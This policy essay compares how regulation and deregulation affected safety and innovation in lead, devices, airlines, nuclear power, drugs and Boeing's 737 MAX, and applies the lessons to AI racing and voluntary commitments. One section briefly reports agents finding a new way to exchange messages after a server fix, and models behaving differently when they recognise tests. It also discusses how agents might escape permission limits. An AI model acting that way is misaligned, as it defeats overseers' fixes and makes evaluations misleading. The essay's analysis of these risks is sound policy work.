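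The toxicologist R. L. Maynard called the book *Late lessons from early warnings* useful in his review of the same name, but objected that a collection of regulators' mistakes cannot show how often regulators get things right. He also doubted that anyone could find the opposite mistakes, where caution was unnecessary. If a company abandons a promising drug after a worrying laboratory result, nobody learns whether it would have hurt patients.

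The 2001 book's editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. To fill this gap, the agency's second volume, in 2013, included Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They collected 88 cases in which critics had alleged needless regulation and checked each against the scientific literature. A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. Four of the 88 cases qualified. In about a third the danger was real, as with acid rain, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. Most of the rest were alarms that led to no regulation, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, or cases where the critics had considered only one of several risks.

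| False alarm | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| Southern corn leaf blight, 1971 | Encouraged farmers to plant extra corn |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Tried to vaccinate the whole population |
| Saccharin, 1977 | Required a warning label |
| Food irradiation | Was slow to allow it |

The four false alarms among the 88 cases don't establish how often precaution is mistaken, because the list contains only cases that critics had chosen to complain about. Hansen and Tickner also did not count the unsettled third as false alarms, though some of those dangers may turn out not to exist. The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, complained on the website of the Cambridge Network that their definition of a false alarm was so narrow that few cases could meet it. Only one of the four, food irradiation, involved holding back a technology, so the review is little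 evidence of how often governments wrongly block inventions.

Encryption is a better example of that error, and it falls outside health and the environment, the agency's subject. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it always have a way to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption.

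Responding to a false alarm can also injure people. In 1976, after a new flu strain infected 12 soldiers and killed one, the US government set aside $135 million for vaccines and vaccinated 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and some people died from the vaccine. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu reappeared. That would have kept the protection available at much less risk, but officials feared they could not distribute the vaccine in time.

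Hrudey and Leiss (2003) emphasise in *Risk management and precaution* that any method of screening for danger will miss some dangers and raise some false alarms. Suppose regulators screen 1,000 products, of which 20 are seriously dangerous. If they catch 90% of the dangerous products and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones, they stop 18 dangerous products, miss two, and raise 98 false alarms. Most of their warnings are wrong, yet the screening is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous product does more than about five and a half times as much harm as a false alarm. A false alarm that leads to another month of tests does much less harm than one that leads to a ban, so the response to a warning matters as much as its accuracy.

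### The conditions for control after deployment

Five conditions made it easier to control these technologies late. Hosted and open-weight AI models meet them to very different degrees.

Governments could negotiate over CFCs because a small number of companies made most of them. Hosted frontier models are similar, since they have few developers and a regulator could easily contact them all. But concentration also helped the lead industry, which controlled the evidence on lead for 40 years, and AI developers hold most of the records of what their models do. Controlling hosted models after they have spread therefore depends on whether outsiders can examine those records. Few companies train the strongest open-weight models either, but once they publish one, anyone with a copy can distribute it. Governments can restrict the chips that developers need for training, as the United States has done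 with exports. Kapoor and Narayanan consider this a modest measure, but a weak way to keep capabilities from the public.

A technology is easier to bring under control when its harms can be measured. Thalidomide caused a rare type of injury that doctors noticed, and scientists had a long series of ozone measurements. The harm from lead was harder to detect because almost everyone had been exposed. Some AI harms are as easy to notice as a broken computer. Others, such as a slight bias in hiring or a gradual loss of skill among people who rely on a model, would be hard to detect for the same reason as lead. If nearly every employer uses AI, researchers will have no unexposed group for comparison unless someone records how hiring worked beforehand. The developer of a hosted model can search its logs for evidence of harm, but nobody has a complete record of how people use an open-weight model,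 so the evidence has to come from victims.

**An available substitute** helped bring some technologies under control. Refrigerator makers could switch to other gases, and patients to other sedatives. A company that hosts a model can often return customers to the previous version within hours, which is easier than any switch in the six cases. This works when the previous version lacks the fault, but not when the danger comes from an ability that customers value and every recent model has. A corrected version of an open-weight model helps only where people install it, and the history of computer worms suggests many will not.

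The CFC industry took decades to grow, which gave scientists time to measure its effects. A company can offer a hosted AI model to millions of people in a day, but it can also release the model in stages or withdraw it within a day. Copies of an open-weight model can spread just as fast, but they can't be recalled. Slow spread doesn't help when the harm appears even more slowly. Asbestos spread over most of a century, but the cancers appeared so late that the years available for warning passed without effective action.

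Controlling a technology after it has spread works better when the damage can be reversed. Blood lead fell within a few years of the limits on lead, the ozone layer is recovering, and owners could clean infected computers. Lost limbs, lost intelligence and mesothelioma are permanent. With AI, whether the damage can be reversed depends mostly on what the system does, not on how its developer released it. A hospital that loses access to its files can restore them from a backup, but any deaths caused by the outage are permanent.

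Given these conditions, a government could reasonably let many hosted products spread first and correct them later, provided that somebody outside the company can see the problem. Repealing a licence requirement would leave the means of later correction largely intact, but repealing duties to keep records and report incidents would remove some of the information that correction depends on. This approach suits open-weight models with dangerous capabilities much less well. Once published, they are hard to remove, like asbestos already in the walls, and they can also be copied.

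### Where the comparison with AI fails

Lead had the same properties in 1970 as in 1925, so Patterson's evidence, though late, still applied to all leaded petrol on sale. AI developers, however, replace their models within months. A three-year study may describe a model that nobody uses any more, and its conclusions may not hold for the successor. That weakens the case for waiting for complete evidence, but it also means that detailed rules about particular models go out of date.

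The larger difference is that AI systems, unlike chemicals, can respond to attempts to control them. When the EPA limited lead, producers resisted, but officials could take them to court. OpenAI's agents found a new way to exchange messages a day after the company had repaired its server and resumed testing. Models that recognise tests can also behave differently during them, which makes the results misleading, whereas the amount of lead in a child's blood doesn't change because a doctor takes a sample.

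Of the six cases, worms are the most similar to AI agents because they spread without anyone directing them. But the Morris worm used a fixed set of methods, and once programmers had blocked those, no copy could infect a repaired machine. WannaCry could not change its own code to stop checking the web address that a researcher used to halt it. An AI agent that meets a repaired machine can search for a different flaw, so defenders may have to fix flaws faster than the agent finds them. They can use AI to do this, unlike defenders in 1988, but hospitals that took more than two months to install a free patch in 2017 would probably struggle to keep up.

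Bacteria also reproduce on their own. For recombinant DNA research, the scientists at Asilomar asked for strains that would die outside the laboratory, rather than relying on catching bacteria after they escaped. The nearest equivalent for AI is an agent that can work only on its developer's computers, with permissions that expire unless a person renews them. Developers can build these limits into systems they host, though an agent that obtains another company's model or stolen credentials might get around them. Developers cannot enforce the limits on an open-weight model, because anyone who runs a copy can remove them.

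## What regulation and deregulation did to safety and innovation in other industries

The histories of lead and asbestos show how long governments took to act, but not how many injuries a particular rule prevented. To estimate that, researchers have to work out what would have happened without the rule. The best studies use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes in a group affected by a rule change with changes over the same years in a similar group that was not affected. If accidents fall by 30 a year in the first group and by 20 in the second, researchers attribute only the extra 10 to the rule change. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the change, which nobody can fully check.

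### Lighter review of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. The maker of a Class III device usually has to submit clinical evidence before selling it, which costs an average of $75 million according to an industry survey. The maker of a Class II device usually has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which costs about $24 million and takes ten months. For a Class I device, registering the factory is generally enough. The FDA sometimes moves a type of device into a lower class. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) compared devices that moved with similar devices that did not.

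Innovation rose most after moves from Class III to Class II. The FDA made 12 such moves on its own initiative, including one for daily-wear soft contact lenses. Relative to the comparison devices, each device type gained about 12 patent filings a year on a base of eight, and three new products a year on a base of one. Companies with the least experience of FDA procedures increased their submissions most. After moves from Class II to Class I, the gain in patents was smaller and not statistically significant in Rogers's preferred comparison, but the price of outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by more than a quarter. These results are good evidence that expensive review slows progress.

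The safety results are harder to interpret. Rogers counted serious incidents in the FDA's database of reports and obtained these figures in his preferred comparison:

| Move | Hospitalisations per device type per year, before | Estimated change | Deaths per device type per year, before | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class III to Class II | 0.25 | +2.97 | 0.08 | +0.89 |
| Class II to Class I | 0.14 | −1.77 | 0.21 | −0.43 |

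Rogers's conclusion that severe incidents did not increase is right for moves to Class I. For moves to Class II, his estimates show about three more hospitalisations a year whichever comparison group he used, but the increase is statistically significant only with his preferred group. Some of the increase may have come from more patients using the devices. Rogers could not check this because he could match only three of the 12 device types to records of medical procedures. The effect on safety is therefore least clear for moves to Class II, which did the most for innovation.

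Devices moved to Class I had caused only 0.14 hospitalisations a year on average before the move, so they could not have improved by 1.77. The estimated improvement is that large because reports about the comparison devices rose, while the deregulated devices mostly avoided the increase. Rogers found a similar pattern in the smaller group of devices that he could match to procedures, after adjusting for use.

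He suggests that litigation was the reason. During the period he studied, a company with a Class II device could often defend itself in court by pointing to the FDA's clearance. When its device moved to Class I, it lost that defence and had more to fear from lawsuits. Two findings support this explanation. Safety improved mainly at large companies, which could not escape a big judgment by going bankrupt. And safety did not change when, in 2015, the FDA deregulated another group of devices whose makers had already lost the defence.

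If Rogers is right, ending the review was safe partly because liability increased at the same time. The White House's framework for AI would instead weaken both state rules and developers' liability. Rogers proposes that smaller companies might have to carry insurance, so that someone would have a financial reason to check their work too.

His results also depend on how long a type of device has existed. He estimates that moving a type from Class III to Class II makes it less safe only if it has existed for less than about 30 years. For a move from Class II to Class I, the threshold is about 63 years. By those ages, doctors and engineers know how the devices fail. The thresholds come from fitting a straight line to scattered data, so the exact ages mean little. But the finding that deregulation is riskier for newer types of device is important for AI, where developers replace their models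 within months. The FDA had also chosen to deregulate devices it already considered relatively safe, and Rogers calls review before sale a compelling approach for high-risk, groundbreaking products.

Regulators can reduce some of the burden on device makers without giving up the review. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School found in 30 years of FDA data that a new kind of device spends about 34% longer in approval than the first product to follow it. The delay costs the maker about 7% of the product's expected lifetime revenue and discourages small companies from going first. Stern suggests that the FDA could reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance sooner.

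### Airlines and nuclear plants without price controls

In 1978 Congress deregulated American airlines by phasing out federal control of fares and routes. Critics feared that competing airlines would save money on maintenance and training. In *Fear of Flying?*, Rose (1991) tested this by extending the 1955–1977 trend in accidents per departure to 1990. Accident rates after deregulation stayed close to the trend, and the average rate in the ten years after 1978 was 54% lower than in the ten years before.

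Rose also cites other researchers' findings that a passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from one in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to one in 7.4 million in 1979–86, and that accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71%. That was a larger drop than for accidents in general, the opposite of what one would expect if airlines had neglected maintenance. Two organisations that favour deregulation report similar results. An article in the Cato Institute's *Airline Safety Debate* describes a study of airline deaths from 1964 to 1986 that found no harmful effect from deregulation. The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Safety* counts 46 fatal accidents involving American carriers in the 1970s and 30 in the 1990s.

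Congress deregulated the whole airline industry at once, so no group of airlines kept the old rules for comparison, which weakens this evidence. Better engines and navigation might have hidden a small loss of safety. Rose noted that accident rates from 1987 to 1990 were slightly above the trend, but four years were too few to say why.

There were also signs that competition could affect safety. Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality*, a study of 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986, found that less profitable carriers had more accidents, particularly if they were small. When an airline's operating margin was five percentage points higher, it had about 5% fewer accidents the following year and over 15% fewer fatal ones. From 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of dying on a flight was one in 870,000 with a new airline, compared with one in 11.8 million with an established carrier. However,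 the figure for new airlines is based on only three fatal accidents, each at a different one of the 19 airlines, so it could easily have been very different.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to certify aircraft and license pilots after the economic deregulation of airlines in 1978. That year it also tightened its rules for commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft on short routes. It required better training and maintenance, and for the first time listed the minimum equipment a flight must carry. The death rate among commuter passengers then fell by more than half, mostly because equipment failure, pilot error and weather caused fewer accidents. The changes made in 1978 therefore provide evidence for both removing economic rules and strengthening safety rules.

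Cheaper fares may have saved more lives by reducing driving than any change in the safety of flying did. One study that Rose reviewed estimated that deregulation prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year by leading people to fly instead of drive. She thought the estimate implausibly large, because it attributed most of the growth in flying to former drivers. But even a fifth of that effect would save more than 300 lives a year, more than the number of passengers who died on American airlines in any of the previous ten years. A rule can therefore raise risk if it makes the safer choice more expensive. To show the same for AI, someone would have to identify a more dangerous activity that AI replaces and measure how much a rule delays the switch.

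Nuclear power provides a better comparison than airlines because deregulation affected only some plants. Starting in the late 1990s, several states opened their electricity markets to competition, and regulated utilities then sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared those reactors with the ones the utilities kept and found that safety improved after the sales.

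In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) reported that the sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes and fewer serious enforcement actions, and exposed their workers to less radiation. Other researchers had found that these reactors also produced much more electricity. She thinks both improvements happened because an independent company lost money whenever its reactor stopped, while a regulated utility could often pass its costs on to customers. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour loses about $960,000 in sales each day it is closed, or nearly $29 million in a month.

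Owners fear closure partly because the safety regulator can order it. Hausman warns that her result might not hold if safety rules became weaker, so it doesn't show that markets can replace the regulator. She adds that the owner of a reactor that is about to close for good has less reason to repair it, and that limited liability leaves owners with too little incentive to prevent a catastrophe.

The improvement may also be smaller than she reported. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis after correcting what they considered problems with her data and methods. The effect on unplanned shutdowns became much smaller, and it was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded in *Comment*. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, found that the effect of electricity reform on reactor reliability varied widely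 by country, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada. There is no sign in the American data that competition made reactors more dangerous, and only weak evidence that it made them safer.

### Safety checks in Boeing's own hands

A government can also loosen regulation by letting a company check its own compliance. The FAA lacks the staff to examine every part of a new aircraft, so for decades it has authorised some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

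The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly. During development Boeing made the software about four times as powerful as planned, and some of the FAA engineers responsible for assessing its safety did not learn of the change. The FAA also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

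A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem. The agency still let airlines fly the aircraft while Boeing worked on the software. A U.S. House committee later investigated and obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees who did certification work reported undue pressure.

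This is one case with no comparison group, so it can't show how often delegation fails. Manufacturers' employees had done certification work for decades while flying became much safer, and FAA engineers might have missed the fault too. But the case does show how delegation can fail. The people checking the aircraft depended on Boeing for their careers, and FAA engineers needed Boeing to tell them when an important part of the design had changed. In response, Congress passed a law in December 2020 that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and forbids them to pressure employees who act for the FAA.

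Boeing had strong financial reasons to avoid the MAX crashes, but that was not enough to prevent them. The grounding of the plane cost the company an estimated $20 billion, and in 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge. Rose's review found that investors had rarely punished aircraft makers for earlier crashes. Shares in McDonnell Douglas fell by about 10% after one of its DC-10s crashed in Chicago in 1979, and by another 10% when the FAA grounded the model. After other crashes, the market reacted weakly or not at all. Investors may therefore have worried more about regulatory action than about the loss of passengers' trust.

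Many AI rules, including California's SB 53, also rely on developers to assess their own models. The Boeing 737 MAX case suggests that such rules protect the public only if outsiders have the information and expertise to notice when a developer's assessment is wrong or out of date.

### New drugs, small firms and privacy

The economist Sam Peltzman made the most famous estimate of what safety regulation costs. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required drug makers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In a 1973 paper, Peltzman reported that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. He used data from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and attributed the whole shortfall to it. He calculated that the law hurt patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax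 on prescription drugs would have, even after counting what they saved by not buying useless ones.

His prediction relied entirely on older data, with no similar country or group of drugs for comparison. Drug companies might have run out of easy discoveries around 1962, or thalidomide might have made them more careful without any law. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas therefore compared the United States with Britain, where drug makers did not yet need to prove that a drug worked. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American number would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, the law explains only the remaining factor of two, which is still a large effect.

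Counting new drugs also means counting the disappearance of a useless drug as a loss. After 1962 the FDA had to review whether drugs it had approved earlier were effective, and by 1984 it had judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Keeping such drugs off the market was one of the law's purposes. But when a useful drug arrives two years late, people die waiting for it, and neither count includes those deaths. Rogers mentions another argument for regulation, that approval can increase demand for new products because doctors and patients trust them more.

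Rules can discourage innovation among companies they don't yet cover. French labour law imposes many extra duties on firms with 50 or more employees. In a 2023 paper, Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. When demand for their products rose unexpectedly, firms just below the threshold also increased their patenting less than others, presumably because growth would have brought the extra duties. The loss was mainly in minor improvements, and firms remained willing to pursue more radical ideas. They estimated that the rules reduce innovation across France by 5% to 6%.

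The drop near the threshold is convincing because firms with 45 employees should otherwise resemble firms with 55. The national figure is less certain because it depends on an economic model. The rules concern labour, so the study doesn't measure effects on product safety. For AI, the study is relevant to where legislators set thresholds. Utah's failed bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a company might have avoided it by stopping training at 9 × 10^25. A threshold far below the frontier could discourage small companies from growing, while one near the frontier would affect only a few of the richest companies.

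The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in 2018, had a larger measured effect. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, but the researchers argued that fewer launches would eventually mean fewer successes, because nobody can know in advance which new app will become popular. They estimated that the law would reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run.

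The law applied to the whole store, so again there is no unaffected group for comparison, and Google was changing its own requirements for apps in the same period. The researchers also did not try to measure what users gained in privacy. Their figures, like those in the French study, therefore support the claim that regulation slows progress but do not show whether people became safer. Peltzman's work bears more directly on safety because people can die for lack of a drug.

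### Nuclear construction and the deaths from coal

The best evidence that safety rules can raise risk may come from nuclear power. Reactors became several times more expensive to build in the United States during the 1970s and 1980s, utilities cancelled many orders, and coal plants supplied much of the electricity instead.

Analysts disagree about how much of the extra cost was due to regulation. *Nuclear Power* (2026), from the free-market institute AIER, blames government control of the industry and proposes replacing federal rulebooks with safety and insurance arrangements set by the market. The economist Mark Cooper took the opposite view in *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics* (2011), written after that year's accident at Fukushima, Japan, and posted on an anti-nuclear group's website. He argued that reviews after major accidents had revealed severe safety problems that the industry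 had not resolved, and that correcting them is what makes reactors expensive.

A 2020 study of nuclear construction costs by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues supports neither side completely. They found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radioactive material from escaping in an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of this. Regulation may also have caused some of the indirect costs, for example when builders had to redo work after a rule changed, but these are difficult to separate from the costs of poor management. South Korea also regulates reactor safety, yet it reduced its construction costs by building the same designs repeatedly.

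The deaths from other fuels are easier to estimate. In 2007 Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that European coal power causes roughly 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly from air pollution, compared with about three for gas and less than 0.1 for nuclear. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. At these rates, each year that such a reactor is delayed leads to about 200 deaths if coal supplies the power instead, or about 20 if gas does.

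Germany closed eight nuclear reactors in 2011 and phased out the rest by 2023. In a 2019 working paper, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the electricity replacing nuclear power, largely from coal, was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year. They predicted how each power station would have run without the closures, then applied known relationships between pollution and mortality. Nobody can identify the victims, and the total depends on the accuracy of both steps. Because Germany chose to shut all its reactors, the study measures the effect of a ban rather than of safety rules for running them.

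These estimates make it plausible that excessive caution about nuclear power has caused many more deaths than nuclear accidents have. But the low death rate for nuclear power comes from reactors that operated under strict rules, and it might have been higher without those rules. The argument also depends on knowing how dangerous coal is. For most uses of AI, nobody has a comparable estimate of the harm that a delayed model would have prevented. Researchers might some day be able to estimate this for a model that speeds up the search for new antibiotics, but probably not for a better office assistant.

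### Estimates for AI rules

The main AI rules in California and the EU are too new to have long-term results, so much of the recent writing about their effects relies on analogies with other industries.

Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation*, defend the EU's AI Act partly by pointing to aviation. In 1959, they write, a passenger in the United States or Canada had a one in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure. The recent figure for the United States or the EU is one in 29 million, and they credit increasingly strict safety rules. Advocates of deregulation cite part of the same decline as evidence that ending price controls did no harm. Both may be right, since price controls are not safety rules. But engines, radar and weather forecasts also improved, so the decline alone can't show how much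 regulation contributed.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disputes the claim that deregulation speeds up innovation. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and he cites a review which found that environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. Rules can therefore change what companies invent as well as how much. However, cleaner technology was the purpose of those rules, and a duty to test AI models may not lead to better models. His article is a legal and strategic argument and doesn't measure the effect of any AI rule.

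The most widely quoted figure on the other side comes from CCIA, a trade group that campaigns for federal preemption. Broadband Breakfast reports that its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption by companies. He therefore assumes that state laws slow adoption considerably, that preemption would remove the delay, and that faster adoption would raise productivity enough to yield the revenue. The assumptions about adoption and productivity, like the estimate itself, come from CCIA rather than an independent body.

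The total is sensitive to those assumptions. It would fall to about $320 billion if the effect on tax revenue were half as large, and to about $39 billion if state laws did not slow adoption at all. CCIA represents technology companies, which have an interest in a large number. Even an accurate estimate of the effect on the federal budget would not show whether preemption makes dangerous failures more or less likely.

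Researchers could soon get better evidence by using the French study's method. If developers are trying to avoid the duties attached to large models, an unusual number of training runs should stop just below the legal threshold. Effects on safety would be harder to study, because a new duty to report incidents raises the number of reports even when the number of incidents stays the same.

### How far the results apply to AI

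The word deregulation covers quite different changes in these industries. In most of them, important safeguards stayed in place.

| Case | What the government loosened | Safety rules that remained | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices moved to Class II | Clinical review before sale | Lighter review, incident reports | Probably little changed |
| Devices moved to Class I | Most review before sale | Registration, incident reports | Increased |
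| Airlines | Control of fares and routes | FAA certification and inspection | Remained |
| Nuclear plants | Control of electricity prices | Federal licensing and inspection | Limited before and after |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Direct checking by FAA staff | Design standards | Remained |

Deregulation ended price controls on airlines but kept their safety regulator. The closest equivalent in AI policy would be the White House's proposal for faster power permits for data centres, which would change the economics of the industry without changing any safety duty. By contrast, if Congress barred states from regulating AI development without writing duties of its own, no agency would have the power to stop the use of a dangerous model as the FAA can ground an aircraft. Rose's results cannot show that this would be safe, because every airline in her study operated under safety regulation.

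Companies also remained liable in most of these cases, and makers of devices that moved to Class I faced more liability than before. An injured patient can usually name the manufacturer, and a crashed aircraft leaves wreckage and a flight recorder. People harmed by an AI agent may not know which company's model it used. If they can't sue successfully, AI companies will face less of the pressure that Rogers thinks kept device makers careful. The results for devices therefore apply best to AI products with an identifiable maker and a traceable injury, such as software that reads X-rays.

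Records of frequent, small accidents are weak evidence about rare catastrophes. Hausman had to use fires and unplanned power changes as a proxy for meltdown risk, assuming that they rise and fall together. Suppose the chance of a meltdown is one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and that competition doubles it. Fifty reactors operating for ten years would then have about a 10% chance of at least one meltdown instead of about 5%. Most likely there would be none either way, so a researcher would see no difference in the record.

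Small accidents may become rarer while the risk of a large one grows, if the large one has a different cause. Airlines began flying the 737 MAX in 2017, when nobody in the world died in an accident on a commercial passenger jet. The plane's flight-control software, MCAS, already had its fault, but the industry's accident statistics did not reveal it.

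## Whether competing developers take enough care without binding rules

Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry because Airbus was already selling a more fuel-efficient rival. AI developers face similar pressure, and each has to decide how much time to spend on safety without knowing what its rivals will do. Game theory can show when this leads them to take too little care, and the developers' record gives some idea of whether they do.

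### A race in which care takes time

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, and chooses a level of care, *s*, between 0 and 1. Care takes time, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI is safe with probability *s*. If the AI is unsafe, it causes a disaster and every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

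Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses care *s*, the next team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to that team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking therefore pays whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. To stay ahead, the leader can take no more care than

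*s* = Δ/*e*,

or full care if Δ/*e* is above 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's AI is safe with a probability of 60%. If enmity rises to 1, the figure falls to 30%. If the lead then shrinks to 0.1, it falls to 10%.

More rivals reduce care because the best two of many teams are usually closer together than the best two of a few. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 4, the formula gives these average risks of disaster:

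| Number of teams | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 23% |
| 5 | 27% | 45% |

According to the paper, teams also take less care when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is barely ahead has to drop nearly all its precautions to keep its lead, but it has less reason to do so if it is unsure where it stands.

These results assume that care only slows a developer down. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes this with his idea of a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. If the racing model is changed so that a careful team regains half of the lost time through better staff and more customers,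 the leader can take twice as much care without being overtaken. However, this effect is limited to care that recruits and customers can see.

The model also assumes a single race and leaves out courts that could make developers pay for damage. Real developers may face such liability, and they release one AI system after another and can learn from each other's accidents.

### When a catastrophe would hurt every developer

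In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a losing team with high enmity has little to fear from a disaster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes instead that a catastrophe at any developer would wipe out every developer's future profits. This gives each developer a reason to slow down, and Gan examines whether that reason is strong enough.

Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. The period in question begins when AI can automate AI engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Going more slowly gives safety research more time to accumulate. If the developers acted as one, they would accept another month of delay whenever it reduced the total hazard by more than *r*, the monthly rate at which they discount later profits. A competing developer accepts the delay only if it reduces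 the hazard by at least

*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*.

Here *N* is the number of developers, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning the main commercial prize, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. *r* is multiplied by *N* because each developer counts only its own share of the hazard it creates for everyone. The rest of the expression represents the prize it hopes to take from rivals. With three developers, a discount rate of 0.25%, *κ* of 0.075 and *π* of 0.5, the result is 8.25%, or 33 times what the developers would require if they acted together.

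| Case | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five competing developers | 15 months | 81% |
| Three competing developers | 18 months | 75% |
| Two competing developers | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| Three developers under a common speed rule | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are illustrative. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose *κ* so that three competing developers would spend half their computing power on capabilities. Gan therefore assumes that developers race and uses the model to work out what could be driving them. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule reduces it to about 4%. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, no value of *κ* reproduces the assumed speed. In surveys, AI researchers'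 median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are only 5% to 10%, although the researchers were not asked to assume a full-speed race.

In the model, one developer also achieves little by slowing down alone. If one of the three almost stops capability research, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as a common rule would bring.

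Competition also weakens rules that require more care but don't limit speed. If every developer had to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, even though each would respond by racing faster. In *H* = *n* × *p* × *L*, the rule lowers *p* but developers raise *n*. The rule is still worth having because it removes more than a quarter of the risk.

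The two papers have different implications for openness. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing how capable their rivals are makes developers more dangerous. In Gan's, developers slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their capability findings immediately, because nobody can get ahead. Legislators should therefore be careful about what they ask developers to disclose. Incident reports disclose failures, but announcing that an unreleased model is far ahead may make rivals hurry. Gan's result also requires developers to publish their findings in full and without delay, and it doesn't account for what criminals and foreign rivals might do with them.

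### Promises that nobody enforces

In May 2023 the Biden White House called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to ETO AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Later that year it obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies, and sixteen eventually signed. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was just over half. On protecting model parameters from theft, the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

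A low score might mean that a company did the work and kept it secret, which is sensible for some security measures. But if outsiders cannot tell a secretive company from a negligent one, negligence does not hurt a company's reputation.

The chemical industry has a longer record of self-regulation. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the main American trade association required its members to sign up to a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. It did not at first require outside inspections or punish members that fell short. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that members reduced their toxic emissions more slowly than other chemical companies did. Companies that polluted more were also more likely to be members, perhaps because they had the most to gain from a better image.

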